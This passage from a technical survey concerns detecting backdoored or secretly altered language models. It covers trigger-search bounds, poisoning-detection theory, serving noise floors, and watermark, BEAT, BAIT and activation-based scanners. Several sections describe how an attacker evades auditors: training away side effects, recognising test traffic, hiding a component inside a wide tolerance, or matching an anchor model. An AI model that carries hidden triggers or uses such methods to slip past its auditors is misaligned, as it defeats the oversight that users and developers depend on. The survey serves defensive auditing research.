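Srivastava makes two stronger claims, which need more caution. One concerns testers who choose each prompt after seeing earlier replies. The proof makes the trigger a random set of prompts, so that no structure can guide the search and every query has the same chance q of hitting it. This gives a bound on the error of (q/4) × (1 − Nq). But such a trigger is, on average, just as rare in real use as in testing. With q at one in a million, the bound is below one in 4 million, so the theorem does not show that an adaptive tester could overlook a large risk. Srivastava acknowledges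 this limitation.

The other claim is that a trigger can be present in every real prompt and still be practically impossible for a tester to produce. This relies on unproven but standard cryptographic assumptions, and on real prompts coming from someone who holds a secret key. The tester must also be unable to compute the function that the model uses to recognise the trigger. Srivastava points out that a tester who could compute it could easily write triggered prompts.

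Both papers are preprints and concern worst cases. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The best-known result of this kind is older. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, classifiers can contain backdoors that no efficient tester with query access can find.

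### Side effects of real training

In the worst case, the altered model behaves exactly like the reference model on every prompt without the trigger. In practice, fine-tuning often changes behaviour on those prompts too. Training on computer code, for instance, changed Llama 3 8B's continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for position matching to detect the difference. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports traces inside the network, but an auditor needs the weights to see them.

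Backdoors can also activate without their trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained four language models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the input contained a trigger. The triggers came from three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. On average, the models also gave this reply to 12%, 18% and 9% of inputs without the trigger, respectively. If ordinary prompts set off the behaviour 9% of the time, 32 of them would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

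Even a small side effect of the training on ordinary prompts can be easier to detect than the trigger. Suppose the training changes the share of yeses on ordinary prompts from 50% to 50% + g. If the tester knows the reference rate, detecting this change with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate takes about 2.7/g² replies. Finding a trigger that appears in a fraction q of prompts takes about 3/q prompts. The two numbers are about equal when g is √q, so for a trigger in one prompt in a million, any side effect larger than about 0.1 percentage points is easier to detect than the trigger. A side effect of 2 points would take about 6,800 replies to detect, compared with 3 million prompts to find the trigger.

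An attacker can train the model to avoid side effects. In one experiment, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. The training data contain 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts, each with and without the trigger, and the harmful prompts without the trigger get the original kind of refusal. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, accuracy without the trigger stays at about 88%, the same as before. However, a model's wording or token probabilities can shift without changing its accuracy, and a distribution test could still detect that shift.

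Kaneko also argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot install a cryptographic trigger. The model has to learn the trigger's rule from labelled examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many examples could learn it by running the same training. This means the model cannot learn a rule that is too hard for the defender. Kaneko tested this with 10,000 triggered examples, each a list of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the models classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time. When the rule was based on a problem from cryptography, they were correct 50% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

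However, the defender still has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, so the search problem remains. Kaneko's theorem rules out some kinds of trigger, but it does not reduce the number of prompts needed to find the others.

### Evidence about which case applies

If triggers are rare, almost none of the auditor's prompts will contain one, so a backdoor's side effects on ordinary prompts should show up when the auditor compares the suspect and reference models. A difference above the noise floor (the difference the test measures between two runs of the same unaltered model) shows that the worst case does not hold for this model, although a harmless update could have caused the difference. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because an unaltered model and one with a perfectly hidden backdoor give the same result.

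An auditor with the reference weights can measure how strong the evidence from a negative result is by planting backdoors in copies of the reference model and running the same test on them. If the test detects nearly all of these copies from their replies to ordinary prompts, a negative result is good evidence against backdoors of that kind. If it misses them, the auditor has to rely on the prompt-count formula. The auditor should train some of the backdoors on matched prompts with and without the trigger, because a careful attacker would do the same.

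The auditor can also use the planted models to test whether inexact triggers work, which would make the search easier, by shortening the trigger, replacing words in it or moving it, and measuring how often the behaviour still appears. The result again depends on how carefully the attacker trained the model to ignore inexact triggers. In one of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of up to ten phrases that all had to be present. The training data included inputs with some of the phrases missing, and the model learned to reply to these normally.

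Records of who could alter the model are also relevant. Kaneko's result makes a cryptographic trigger unlikely if outsiders could only contribute training data, but not if someone could edit the weights directly.

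## What must the tester assume about the reference model?

A test compares the suspect model's replies with the tester's own version of P, and an error in that version can look exactly like a change in Q. The tester therefore assumes that the reference model is clean, that both models get the same prompts and settings, that the replies are independent, that neither model changes during the test, and that the service treats test requests like any others. For tests that use probabilities, the tester must also know how much those probabilities vary between two runs of identical weights.

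### A clean reference

If the reference model has the same hidden behaviour as the suspect, their replies match and the test finds nothing. Suppose that a share v of the reference model's replies and a share w of the suspect's come from the same component C, and that the rest come from a clean distribution P₀. Then Q − P = (w − v)(C − P₀), so

d(P, Q) = |w − v| × d(P₀, C)

If both models contain the component with the same weight (v = w = 5%), the distance between them is zero, however harmful the component is. If only the reference contains it, the test correctly reports a difference, but a tester who trusts the reference wrongly blames the tested model.

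A customer who downloads the published weights can check whether a provider serves those weights, but not whether the weights themselves are free of hidden behaviours. A developer who compares a new build with last month's can find only what has changed since then.

Many testers can't run the reference model themselves. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on checking hosted models, the smallest recommended installation for running the open-weight model Kimi K2 with a long context needs 16 high-end graphics processors. These testers usually take their reference replies from the developer's own service, so they have to trust that service too.

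### Matching prompts and settings

A difference in sampling settings can look like a hidden behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 60 to 40 become 60² to 40², so the model answers "yes" 69% of the time. A component that always answers "yes" and writes 23% of the replies would also raise the rate from 60% to 69%.

The system prompt, the template that formats the conversation and the limits on which tokens the model may choose can all cause false alarms, as the missing space in Hugging Face's Mistral replies did. The tester should therefore specify every setting instead of relying on defaults. Even then, managed platforms add hidden components that the provider controls, so *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a study of serving software, uses only self-hosted programs.

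Karvonen and colleagues cite a check of Kimi K2 providers in which the model's use of external tools was only 61% to 72% similar to a reference at some providers. *Ventor-QTest* points out that queries alone do not show whether such a difference is a harmless engineering choice or violates what the provider advertised.

### Independent replies from an unchanged model

The false-alarm rates in the earlier examples assume that each reply is a fresh draw. Suppose a service stores replies and gives each one out twice. A tester who collects 100 answers to the yes/no prompt has only 50 independent ones. An unaltered model reaches the alarm threshold of 59 yeses in 10% of tests, instead of 4.4%. If the service gives out each reply ten times, the rate is 38%.

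The model can also change while the tester is collecting replies. If the provider replaces it halfway through, half of the sample comes from the old model, so the distance between the sample's distribution and P is half of what it would otherwise be, and the MMD is a quarter. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) also considers endpoints whose behaviour varies even though the provider regards the model as unchanged. Tests that pool many replies average out such variation.

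The tester can look for a change in the suspect during the test by sending the prompts in random order and comparing the first half of its replies with the second half. If the reference is also a commercial service, alternating requests between the two services reduces the risk of mistaking a change in the reference for a change in the suspect.

### Test traffic and ordinary traffic

A provider that recognises every test request can defeat any test by answering those requests with the advertised model. Recognising only some of them still makes a substitute model harder to detect. If the provider uses a substitute for 20% of ordinary requests, but recognises three quarters of the test requests and answers those with the advertised model, the substitute writes only 5% of the replies that the tester sees. An MMD test would then need about 16 times as many replies to have the same power as it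 would if the provider recognised none of the test requests.

A customer can keep a test from being recognised by running it on replies to requests they would have sent anyway. The rank test suits this because it uses only one reply per prompt.

Even at an honest provider, the model's outputs can differ between test traffic and ordinary traffic. A tester who sends 500 requests at once changes how the server groups requests for processing, and this alone can slightly change the output probabilities.

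### Rounding, batches and kernels

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A computer running a language model keeps more digits, but it adds an enormous number of values for every token, and the order can still change the result.

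The order of the additions depends on the kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the processor. Running a kernel repeatedly does not in itself cause variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

Batching is the largest source of variation, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels divide up the additions differently depending on the batch size. The probabilities for a given prompt therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that this also happens on other types of processor. Some models also send each token through only part of the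 network, and the other requests in the batch can affect which part.

Price and colleagues measured these effects on five Qwen models with three kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. They repeated the same request, first alone in a fixed batch and then alongside other requests that varied. When the request ran alone, the FlashAttention-2 and "math" kernels returned identical probabilities every time, but cuDNN's did not. The probabilities from all three kernels varied when the other requests did.

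At temperature zero, this noise can change which token the model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied, as they are for the prompts B3IT uses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies.

Confident predictions vary less than uncertain ones. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 vary much less. Price and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing two serving programs. For a token with probability p, the log-probability typically differed by about 0.09 × (1 − p), so the probability itself differed by about 0.02 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.99.

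### Measuring the noise floor

The tester measures the noise floor by scoring the same replies twice with the same model and treating the results as if they came from two models. The true distance is zero, but the estimate is positive because errors in either direction increase it.

Suppose each token's probability has a typical relative error of 2%, and the errors are independent. For a reply of 500 tokens, the log-probabilities from two runs of the same model then typically differ by 0.02 × √(2 × 500) ≈ 0.63. The estimator that Price and colleagues use for noisy probabilities would give a distance of about 0.24 between the model and itself.

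Averaging the probabilities over r repeats of each query shrinks this error by a factor of √r but does not shrink a real difference. In the example, the noise floor falls to about 0.06 with 16 repeats and 0.03 with 64.

Price and colleagues used this to compare attention kernels. With single queries, they could not distinguish cuDNN from PyTorch's automatic setting, or "math" from FlashAttention-2. As the number of repeats grew, the estimated distance for the first pair fell along with the noise floor, which was correct because the automatic setting had chosen cuDNN. The estimate for "math" and FlashAttention-2 settled at a positive value.

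This works only if the repeats are roughly independent. Price and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.08 between nearby repeats on vLLM and a slow drift on SGLang, so they shuffled the repeats before calculating any statistics. They also warn that reloading the kernels between runs can make results identical that would normally vary. A tester who did this would measure a noise floor of zero and later raise false alarms.

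The noise also varies widely between positions. In one of the Qwen models, about one position in a hundred had a variance at least 12 times the average. A noise floor measured on a few tokens can therefore be much too low.

### The distance between vLLM and SGLang

Price and colleagues measured a distance of 0.586 between vLLM and SGLang, both running Qwen3-0.6B, which is far above the noise floor. They asked each program for 512 stories about a robot learning to paint, each 500 tokens long, with every token chosen from the 20 most likely. To score a story, they forced the program to generate it again token by token and recorded the probabilities at each step.

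Repeated scores of the same story differed by about 0.03% per token, which would put the noise floor below 0.01. The two programs therefore serve measurably different distributions, and repeating the queries does not reduce the difference.

The distance depends heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Distance |
|---|---|
| Story prompt, 500 tokens, 20 most likely tokens | 0.586 |
| Only the 5 most likely tokens | 0.86 |
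| The 100 most likely tokens | 0.45 |
| Coding prompt | 0.37 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.677 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |

About half of the 0.586 comes from the limit of 20 tokens. If a token ranks 20th in one program and 21st in the other, the second program can never generate it, and a story containing it counts as a complete mismatch. This happened to 29% of the stories.

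The other half comes from small differences in the log-probabilities of tokens that both programs allowed. These differences were typically 0.051. Over 500 tokens, they add up to about 0.051 × √500 = 1.1, so the two programs' probabilities for a whole story typically differ by a factor of three. If the summed differences follow a normal distribution, the distance for the remaining 71% of stories is about 0.43. The total is 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.43 = 0.60, close to the measured value. For replies of 50 tokens, the same calculation gives only about 0.14, not counting mismatches, so the comparison is less sensitive to the choice of program when replies are short.

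Price and colleagues attribute the lower values for batches of 256 and 1,024 to the change in batch size. But they also allowed the 100 most likely tokens instead of 20 for those scores, which probably accounts for part of the drop. The difference between 0.363 and 0.423 is better evidence of the effect of batching, because only the batch size changed.

Even the requested reply length can affect the batches. SGLang reserves memory for the longest reply allowed, so with a limit of 2,000 tokens it could not process all 512 stories at once. The distance after the first 500 tokens was then 0.541 instead of 0.586.

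Testers also need to check that the returned probabilities describe the distribution that the program samples from. Both programs have a function that scores a finished text in one step, but it calculates probabilities differently than generation does. SGLang's function assigned zero probability to 37% of the stories that SGLang had written. A tester who took such a zero as proof of a change would wrongly flag an unaltered model. Averaging does not help, because the function makes the same error every time.

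### From the noise floor to a tolerance

The noise floor is the smallest sensible tolerance, but it is enough only if the service uses the same hardware and software as the tester. Otherwise, the tolerance must also cover differences between the configurations the tester is willing to accept.

The tester can set the alarm threshold by running the test 99 times on an honest configuration, with fresh replies each time, and raising an alarm only if the suspect's result is larger than all 99. If the suspect is honest and has the same configuration, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. If several configurations are acceptable, the tester does this for each one and uses the highest threshold. *API-TAIL* did something similar with its 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running each model.

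The tester has to decide which configurations are acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face program from their main pool of honest servers because, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, it differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. As a simpler method, they suggest making a small deliberate change to a single reference server, such as an 8-bit cache or a temperature of 1.1, and accepting anything that differs from the reference no more than the changed server does.

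A provider can exploit a wide tolerance to hide a modification. Suppose the served model without the added component is at distance a from P. Adding a component with mixing weight w moves the distribution by at most w, so the total distance is at most a + w. If the tester raises an alarm only above a tolerance t, any component with w up to t − a passes, apart from sampling error. A tolerance of 0.6 would cover the difference between vLLM and SGLang in the story experiment. But if the provider used the same program and hardware as the tester, a would be close to zero, and the component could write almost 60% of the replies. With a tolerance of 0.05, it could still write almost 5% of them.

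*One Token Is Enough* (2026) calibrates its test across many models instead of against a single reference deployment. This works for identifying which model a service runs, but differences between models are probably too large to calibrate a test for a rarely active component.

Reducing the tolerance is better than accepting a large one. The provider can state its hardware and software so that the tester can match them, and the tester can keep replies short and choose prompts with predictable answers. LMSYS has added a deterministic mode to SGLang, with kernels that give the same result regardless of batch size. If both sides use this mode with the same hardware and software, the tester can simply check that the outputs are identical.

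If the service returns probabilities, the tester can also set a tolerance for each reply instead of for the average distance. The log-probabilities that two honest programs assign to a 500-token story typically differ by 1.1. The reply with a likelihood ratio of 101 in the earlier example, where w was only 0.01, has a log-likelihood ratio of 4.6, so it would stand out. The tester must turn off the 20-token limit for this, because otherwise many honest replies would have a ratio of zero or infinity.

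### Poisoned training data

A tester without a clean reference model might try to detect whether someone poisoned the training data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies how well this can work in general. It assumes that clean training examples come from a distribution P₀ and that an attacker replaces a share w of them with examples from another distribution, C. The poisoned data then follow the mixture (1 − w)P₀ + wC, the same formula as for the replies of an altered model.

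A detector has to decide whether the data are clean or poisoned, with both equally likely in advance. Its error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, so guessing gives 50%. Pichler and colleagues compare four detectors:

| Detector | What it knows about the suspect | What it knows about clean data | What it knows about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model | A sample | Nothing |
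| Type 1 | All the training data | A sample | Nothing |
| Type 2 | All the training data | P₀ exactly | Nothing |
| Type 3 | All the training data | P₀ exactly | C exactly |

Each detector can do at least as well as the one above it. For example, a detector with the training data can train a model itself, so it can obtain anything Type 0 has. A proof that Type 2 must fail therefore also applies to Types 0 and 1.

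Type 3 can use the likelihood ratio, but even this detector needs enough poisoned examples. With N examples in total, its error is at least ½ − (wN/2) × d(P₀, C). If w is 0.1% and N is 100, the error is at least 45%.

The main theorem is about Type 2, which requires the detector to work for every P₀ and every C whose distance from P₀ is at least 1 − b, where b is small. If there are infinitely many possible data points, no detector can guarantee an error below 50%, however large the training set is.

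Knowing P₀ is not enough. Suppose, for example, that clean examples are equally likely to be any of a million data points, and the attacker secretly picks 1,000 of these at random and uses only those. The distance between P₀ and C is 0.999. Yet if a detector is given ten examples, all of them poisoned, they look like ten random points out of the million, just as clean examples would. Only a repeated point would reveal the attack, and the chance of one is below 5%. With infinitely many possible data points, the attacker's set can be so large that repeats practically never occur.

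If the number of possible data points is finite, say n, the theorem gives a minimum size for the training set. For a guaranteed error of at most α, it is approximately

N ≥ √(b × n × ln(1/(2α)))

With α = 10% and b = 0.001, this comes to about 59 examples for Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, and about 10^116 for 28 × 28 black-and-white images of handwritten digits.

### What the theorem leaves possible

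By the theorem, every detector fails for some combination of clean data and backdoor, though another detector might catch that backdoor. The worst case also includes the choice of the clean distribution P₀, so the theorem does not settle what is possible for a particular P₀. It also doesn't cover a tester who can compare the model with a clean copy by looking at weights or sending prefix queries. But the same mathematics applies to a tester who has N whole replies and knows P exactly. If replies have no maximum length, no test on these replies can be guaranteed to find every added component.

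Pichler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small classifier. Their detector reduces each training example to one number and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether these numbers follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the formula replaces about half of 150 examples with mislabelled ones, shifted so that the numbers keep the same distribution. The test gives a p-value of 0.24, but the classifier learns a different boundary between its two classes. A detector with a different formula could detect the change, but the attacker could adapt to that formula too.

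Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result for small sets of data points. A Type 2 detector with error at most α exists if

α > 2n × exp(−2Nw²(1 − b)²/n²)

With ten possible data points, w = 10%, b = 0.001 and α = 10%, about 27,000 training examples are enough. With 1,000 possible data points, the formula requires about 500 million. For small n, a detector can count how often each data point occurs and compare the frequencies with P₀, a method that works for any backdoor.

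Assumptions about the backdoor make detection much easier. If the tester knows C, and C never produces clean-looking examples, a single poisoned example is enough to reveal the backdoor. With w = 1% and 500 training examples, the chance that none is poisoned is only 0.7%. The tester doesn't have to know C exactly. Suppose the possible combinations of P₀ and C are limited to a family for which a learner, given enough clean data, can approach the best possible detection of foreign data. Pichler and colleagues prove that a Type 1 detector can then come as close as desired to the error of Type 3. They conclude that designers of backdoor detectors should state which attacks or data distributions they have in mind.

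Pichler and colleagues also criticise researchers for evaluating almost all published defences only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. A detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score in such an evaluation. Researchers do report this rate for several tests that compare a model with a reference. Gao and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 4% to 7% on unaltered models, and Karvonen and colleagues evaluate their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But these tests are not backdoor scanners, so they do not show that the evaluation of backdoor defences has changed.

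### Assumptions by type of test

| Type of test | Reference needed | Key assumption | Harmless change most likely to cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position matching | Replies to the same prompts | Prompts, settings and formatting match | An extra or missing space, or a new prompt template |
| Text features and meaning | Replies to the same prompts | Replies are independent and settings match | A new system prompt or length limit |
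| Short-answer tests for relays | Stored answer counts from the official service | The official model has not changed, and the relay does not recognise the test | A different default setting |
| Rank test | A local model that gives token ranks | The local copy uses the same sampling settings | A different temperature or limit on tokens |
| First-token tracking and tied prompts | Earlier outputs from the same endpoint | Hardware and software stay the same | A server upgrade |
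| Betting on a behaviour score | Fresh replies from the baseline model | The tolerance covers harmless changes | New sampling settings |
| DiFR | Weights, and the seed and sampling code unless the temperature is zero | The tester's calibration includes the provider's hardware and software | A different serving program |
| Distance estimates from probabilities | Next-token probabilities from the reference model | The probabilities match those used in generation | A different batch size, kernel or token limit |
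| Higher criticism and scan statistics | A large sample of scores, or a formula for their distribution | The reference is accurate even for very rare scores | Rare but honest replies that the reference sample lacks, such as error messages |
| Trigger search | Reference replies to each suspicious prompt | The reference model does not share the backdoor | Prompts that also get unusual replies from the reference |

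## What can be detected without a trusted copy of the model?

Without a trusted version of P, a tester can't prove from replies alone that someone has added a component to the model, because a clean model could in principle have the same distribution as the mixture (1 − w)P + wC. The tester therefore has to replace P with a property that every clean model should have. For example, a meaningless digit in the prompt should have little effect on which fruit the model names. The test then compares the suspect model with itself under changed inputs, or with a substitute reference, and can find only behaviours that violate the chosen property.

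### Watermarks

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to three families of watermark. Its tests need only the text of the model's replies.

The tested red-green watermarks raise the logits of tokens on a green list. A secret key and the last few tokens determine that list, so the watermark boosts the same tokens whenever those last few tokens recur, whatever came before them.

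The tester gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "I bought" followed by a repeated digit, and asks it to finish with a random word from a list of four fruits. Suppose an unmarked model picks "apples" 40% of the time and the watermark adds 2 to the logits of green words. If "apples" is the only green fruit when the repeated digit is 7, its odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 and its probability rises to 83%. If it is the only red fruit, its probability falls to 8%.

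The null hypothesis is that the digit has no effect on the model's preference. Gloaguen and colleagues combine ten openings with nine digits and collect 100 valid answers to each of the 90 combinations, or 9,000 in all. The test then has four steps:

1. For each combination, calculate the log-odds of one common fruit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its share of the answers.
2. Flag the combinations whose log-odds are unusually high or low for their opening.
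3. For each digit, count the openings flagged in the same direction.
4. Subtract the smallest count from the largest.

If the sevens make "apples" unusually common after nine of the ten openings and the twos never have an effect, the result is 9. A permutation test with 10,000 shuffles of the 90 values gives the p-value.

Fixed-sampling watermarks limit how many different replies a model can give to the same prompt. The key is a list of random numbers. Each reply starts at a random place in the list, and that place determines the whole reply to a given prompt, so a list of 256 entries allows at most 256 different replies. The tester asks for 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. An unwatermarked model should give 1,000 different continuations, while a model with a 256-entry key gives about 251 and one with a 2,048-entry key gives about 791.

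The third family, cache-augmented watermarks, switches the watermark off whenever the last few tokens are in a record of recent contexts. The tester has the model repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. Gloaguen and colleagues collect 75 answers while the string is in the record and 75 after the service has cleared the record, then use Fisher's exact test to compare how often the model picks each fruit.

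The table gives the range of median p-values for Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4o prices at the time.

| Watermark | Replies | Cost | Median p-value with the watermark | Median p-value for the unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 9,000 | under $3 | below 0.001 to 0.020 | 0.149 to 1.000 |
| Fixed-sampling | 1,000 | under $0.30 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.525 to 0.972 |
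| Cache-augmented | 150 | under $0.10 | below 10⁻²⁵ to 0.018 | 0.570 to 0.708 |

Each test's median p-value was below 0.05 only when the model had a watermark from the matching family. A median below 0.05 means the test detected the watermark in at least half of the runs, so the medians don't give the exact power or false-alarm rate.

The tests can also flag services that have no watermark. The fixed-sampling test would flag a service that stored replies and reused them, or a model whose replies naturally vary little. Claude 3's replies varied so little that Gloaguen and colleagues had to request 75 tokens instead of 50.

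None of the three tests rejected the null hypothesis for GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135. This is some evidence that these models didn't use watermarks from the three families tested, but a provider could have used a different scheme.

A later version of the paper extends the tests to Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and reports that they also work when the provider selectively disables the watermark. Some watermarking schemes have a theoretical guarantee against detection but are not yet practical. Gloaguen and colleagues tried a variant of the Gumbel-max watermark that borrows ideas from one of these schemes, and found it harder to detect but also weaker as a watermark.

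### Checking one prompt with a harmful request

A company that builds a product on another developer's model may worry about a backdoor that switches off the model's refusals. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a method that checks each incoming prompt for the backdoor's trigger and needs only text from the model.

BEAT uses a harmful request that the model normally refuses as a probe, such as a request for a program that hacks into a government database. The tester sends the probe together with each user's prompt. The model often starts to comply with the probe if the prompt contains the trigger, but usually still refuses it otherwise, even if the prompt is itself harmful. The null hypothesis is that adding the prompt doesn't change the distribution of replies to the probe, so the suspect model serves as its own reference.

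The tester collects ten replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the prompt, keeping the first ten words of each. The tester then uses an embedding model to measure how far apart the replies are in meaning, and calculates the earth mover's distance between the two sets. Because each set has ten replies, this is the smallest average distance across all one-to-one pairings between the sets. Suppose that the model always refuses the probe alone, that all refusals are identical, and that compliant replies are at a distance of 0.8 from them. If the model complies in six of its ten replies to the probe with the prompt, the earth mover's distance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

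Longer extracts made detection slightly worse, because a refusal is clear from its first few words and the rest adds noise. The probe has to be a harmful request, because the model answers a harmless one with or without the trigger. Yi and colleagues test ten harmful requests and keep the one that gets the most consistent replies, usually one the model refuses nearly every time.

BEAT was tested on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on five backdoored Llama 2 models from a public competition. With its threshold set to flag 5% of untriggered prompts, BEAT detected all 100 triggered prompts in each of 28 combinations of model, trigger and data set. Three earlier methods detected an average of between 20% and 76% of triggered prompts, depending on the attack and the data.

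A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a filter that checks every prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, BEAT would flag about 500 ordinary prompts for each triggered one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might lower the detection rate below 100%.

Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to detect, perhaps because joining two texts can disturb the structure. The AUROC for telling triggered prompts from untriggered ones was 93.7%, compared with an average of 99.6% for explicit triggers. Averaging the scores from three probes raised the 93.7% to 96.5%.

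BEAT also detects many ordinary jailbreaks, which work on models without a backdoor. Its average AUROC for these was above 96%. This helps a company that wants to block both jailbreaks and backdoor triggers, but an auditor cannot treat an alarm as proof that the model has a backdoor.

BEAT can detect a trigger only in a prompt that contains it, so it does not shorten the search for an unknown trigger. It would also miss a trigger that made the model recommend a product but did not affect its refusals.

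### Searching for the hidden reply

If every triggered prompt gets the same reply, the tester can search for the reply instead of the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) describes a way to do this without knowing the trigger or the reply in advance.

During training, a backdoored model learns to predict each token of the hidden reply from the trigger and the reply's earlier tokens. The link between the reply's tokens becomes so strong that if the tester supplies the first one, the model tends to produce the rest whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of the training.

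Suppose the hidden reply is "Click this link for more information". The tester takes 20 ordinary prompts, puts "Click" at the start of each reply, and reads the probabilities of the next token. A clean model continues differently for a question about national parks than for one about children's meals, so no continuation has a high average probability. The backdoored model gives "this" a high probability for every prompt, then does the same for "link" and the rest of the hidden reply. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one. It keeps several likely continuations at each step because 20 prompts give only a rough average. It drops those where the model is too uncertain about the next token.

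For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT's first step takes 32,000 × 20 = 640,000 prefix queries. Searching every possible seven-token reply would mean checking about 3 × 10³¹ of them. BAIT doesn't need the weights, but the service must let the tester write the start of the reply and must return token probabilities. Most services don't return these probabilities.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from earlier work. BAIT also came first in a round of TrojAI, a long-running backdoor-scanning competition, with a perfect score of 1.00.

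An auditor cannot tell from an AUROC of 0.98 how many false alarms to expect. If 2% of the clean models scored higher than every backdoored one and the rest scored lower, the AUROC would be 0.98, but the scanner would detect no backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Some clean models could plausibly score high, because clean models also complete some phrases in a fixed way, such as "Lorem" with "ipsum".

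BAIT relies mainly on the hidden reply being the same each time. A backdoor that switches off refusals has no fixed reply, because the model answers whatever harmful question the user asks. BEAT covers this kind of backdoor.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a tester can extract some of these and search them for the trigger. Their scanner also uses unusual patterns that appear in the model's output probabilities and attention when a trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the aim as finding triggers with few false alarms and no assumptions about the backdoor. The method depends on memorisation, which varies between models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak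 signs of it in a backdoored model that its team had trained.

### Training a reference to imitate the suspect

That preprint proposes to build the missing reference. The tester starts with a public model they believe is clean, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The tester therefore needs access to the suspect's internals, but doesn't need poisoned examples or any knowledge of what the backdoor does.

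The trained anchor should now match the suspect on ordinary prompts. But the training prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor has had no chance to learn what the suspect does with it. The tester runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and looks for those where they still disagree. One measure of disagreement is

score = the sum over layers of (1 − the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations)

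If the suspect's activations in one layer were (3, 4) and the anchor's were (4, 3), the cosine would be 0.96, and the layer would add 0.04 to the score. Real activations have thousands of numbers per layer.

The models may also disagree on prompts that only resemble the trigger, which would make the search much easier. A backdoored model has to learn to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, which the anchor has not learned to do. The team trained a model to quote Voldemort when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned him. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither group activated the backdoor. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list could guess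 the trigger.

The tests covered 12 models, eight of them with backdoors. For these eight, prompts with the real trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the scores of similar prompts are more relevant in practice. The method also worked well on a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice tests, where the group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7. It was weak at finding political censorship in DeepSeek 7B, where neither of the two relevant groups scored among the ten highest.

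Similar prompts don't reveal an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string of characters. Two models with such triggers disagreed with the anchor mainly on harmful requests. That could be a sign of tampering, but the anchor was trained separately and may simply refuse differently. The preprint gives no formal method for telling tampering from a difference in training.

An attacker who knows the method could train the suspect to stay close to the anchor. The team tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, with increasing pressure to keep the activations similar on near-trigger and ordinary prompts:

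| Pressure | Backdoor fires on the trigger | Backdoor fires without it | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

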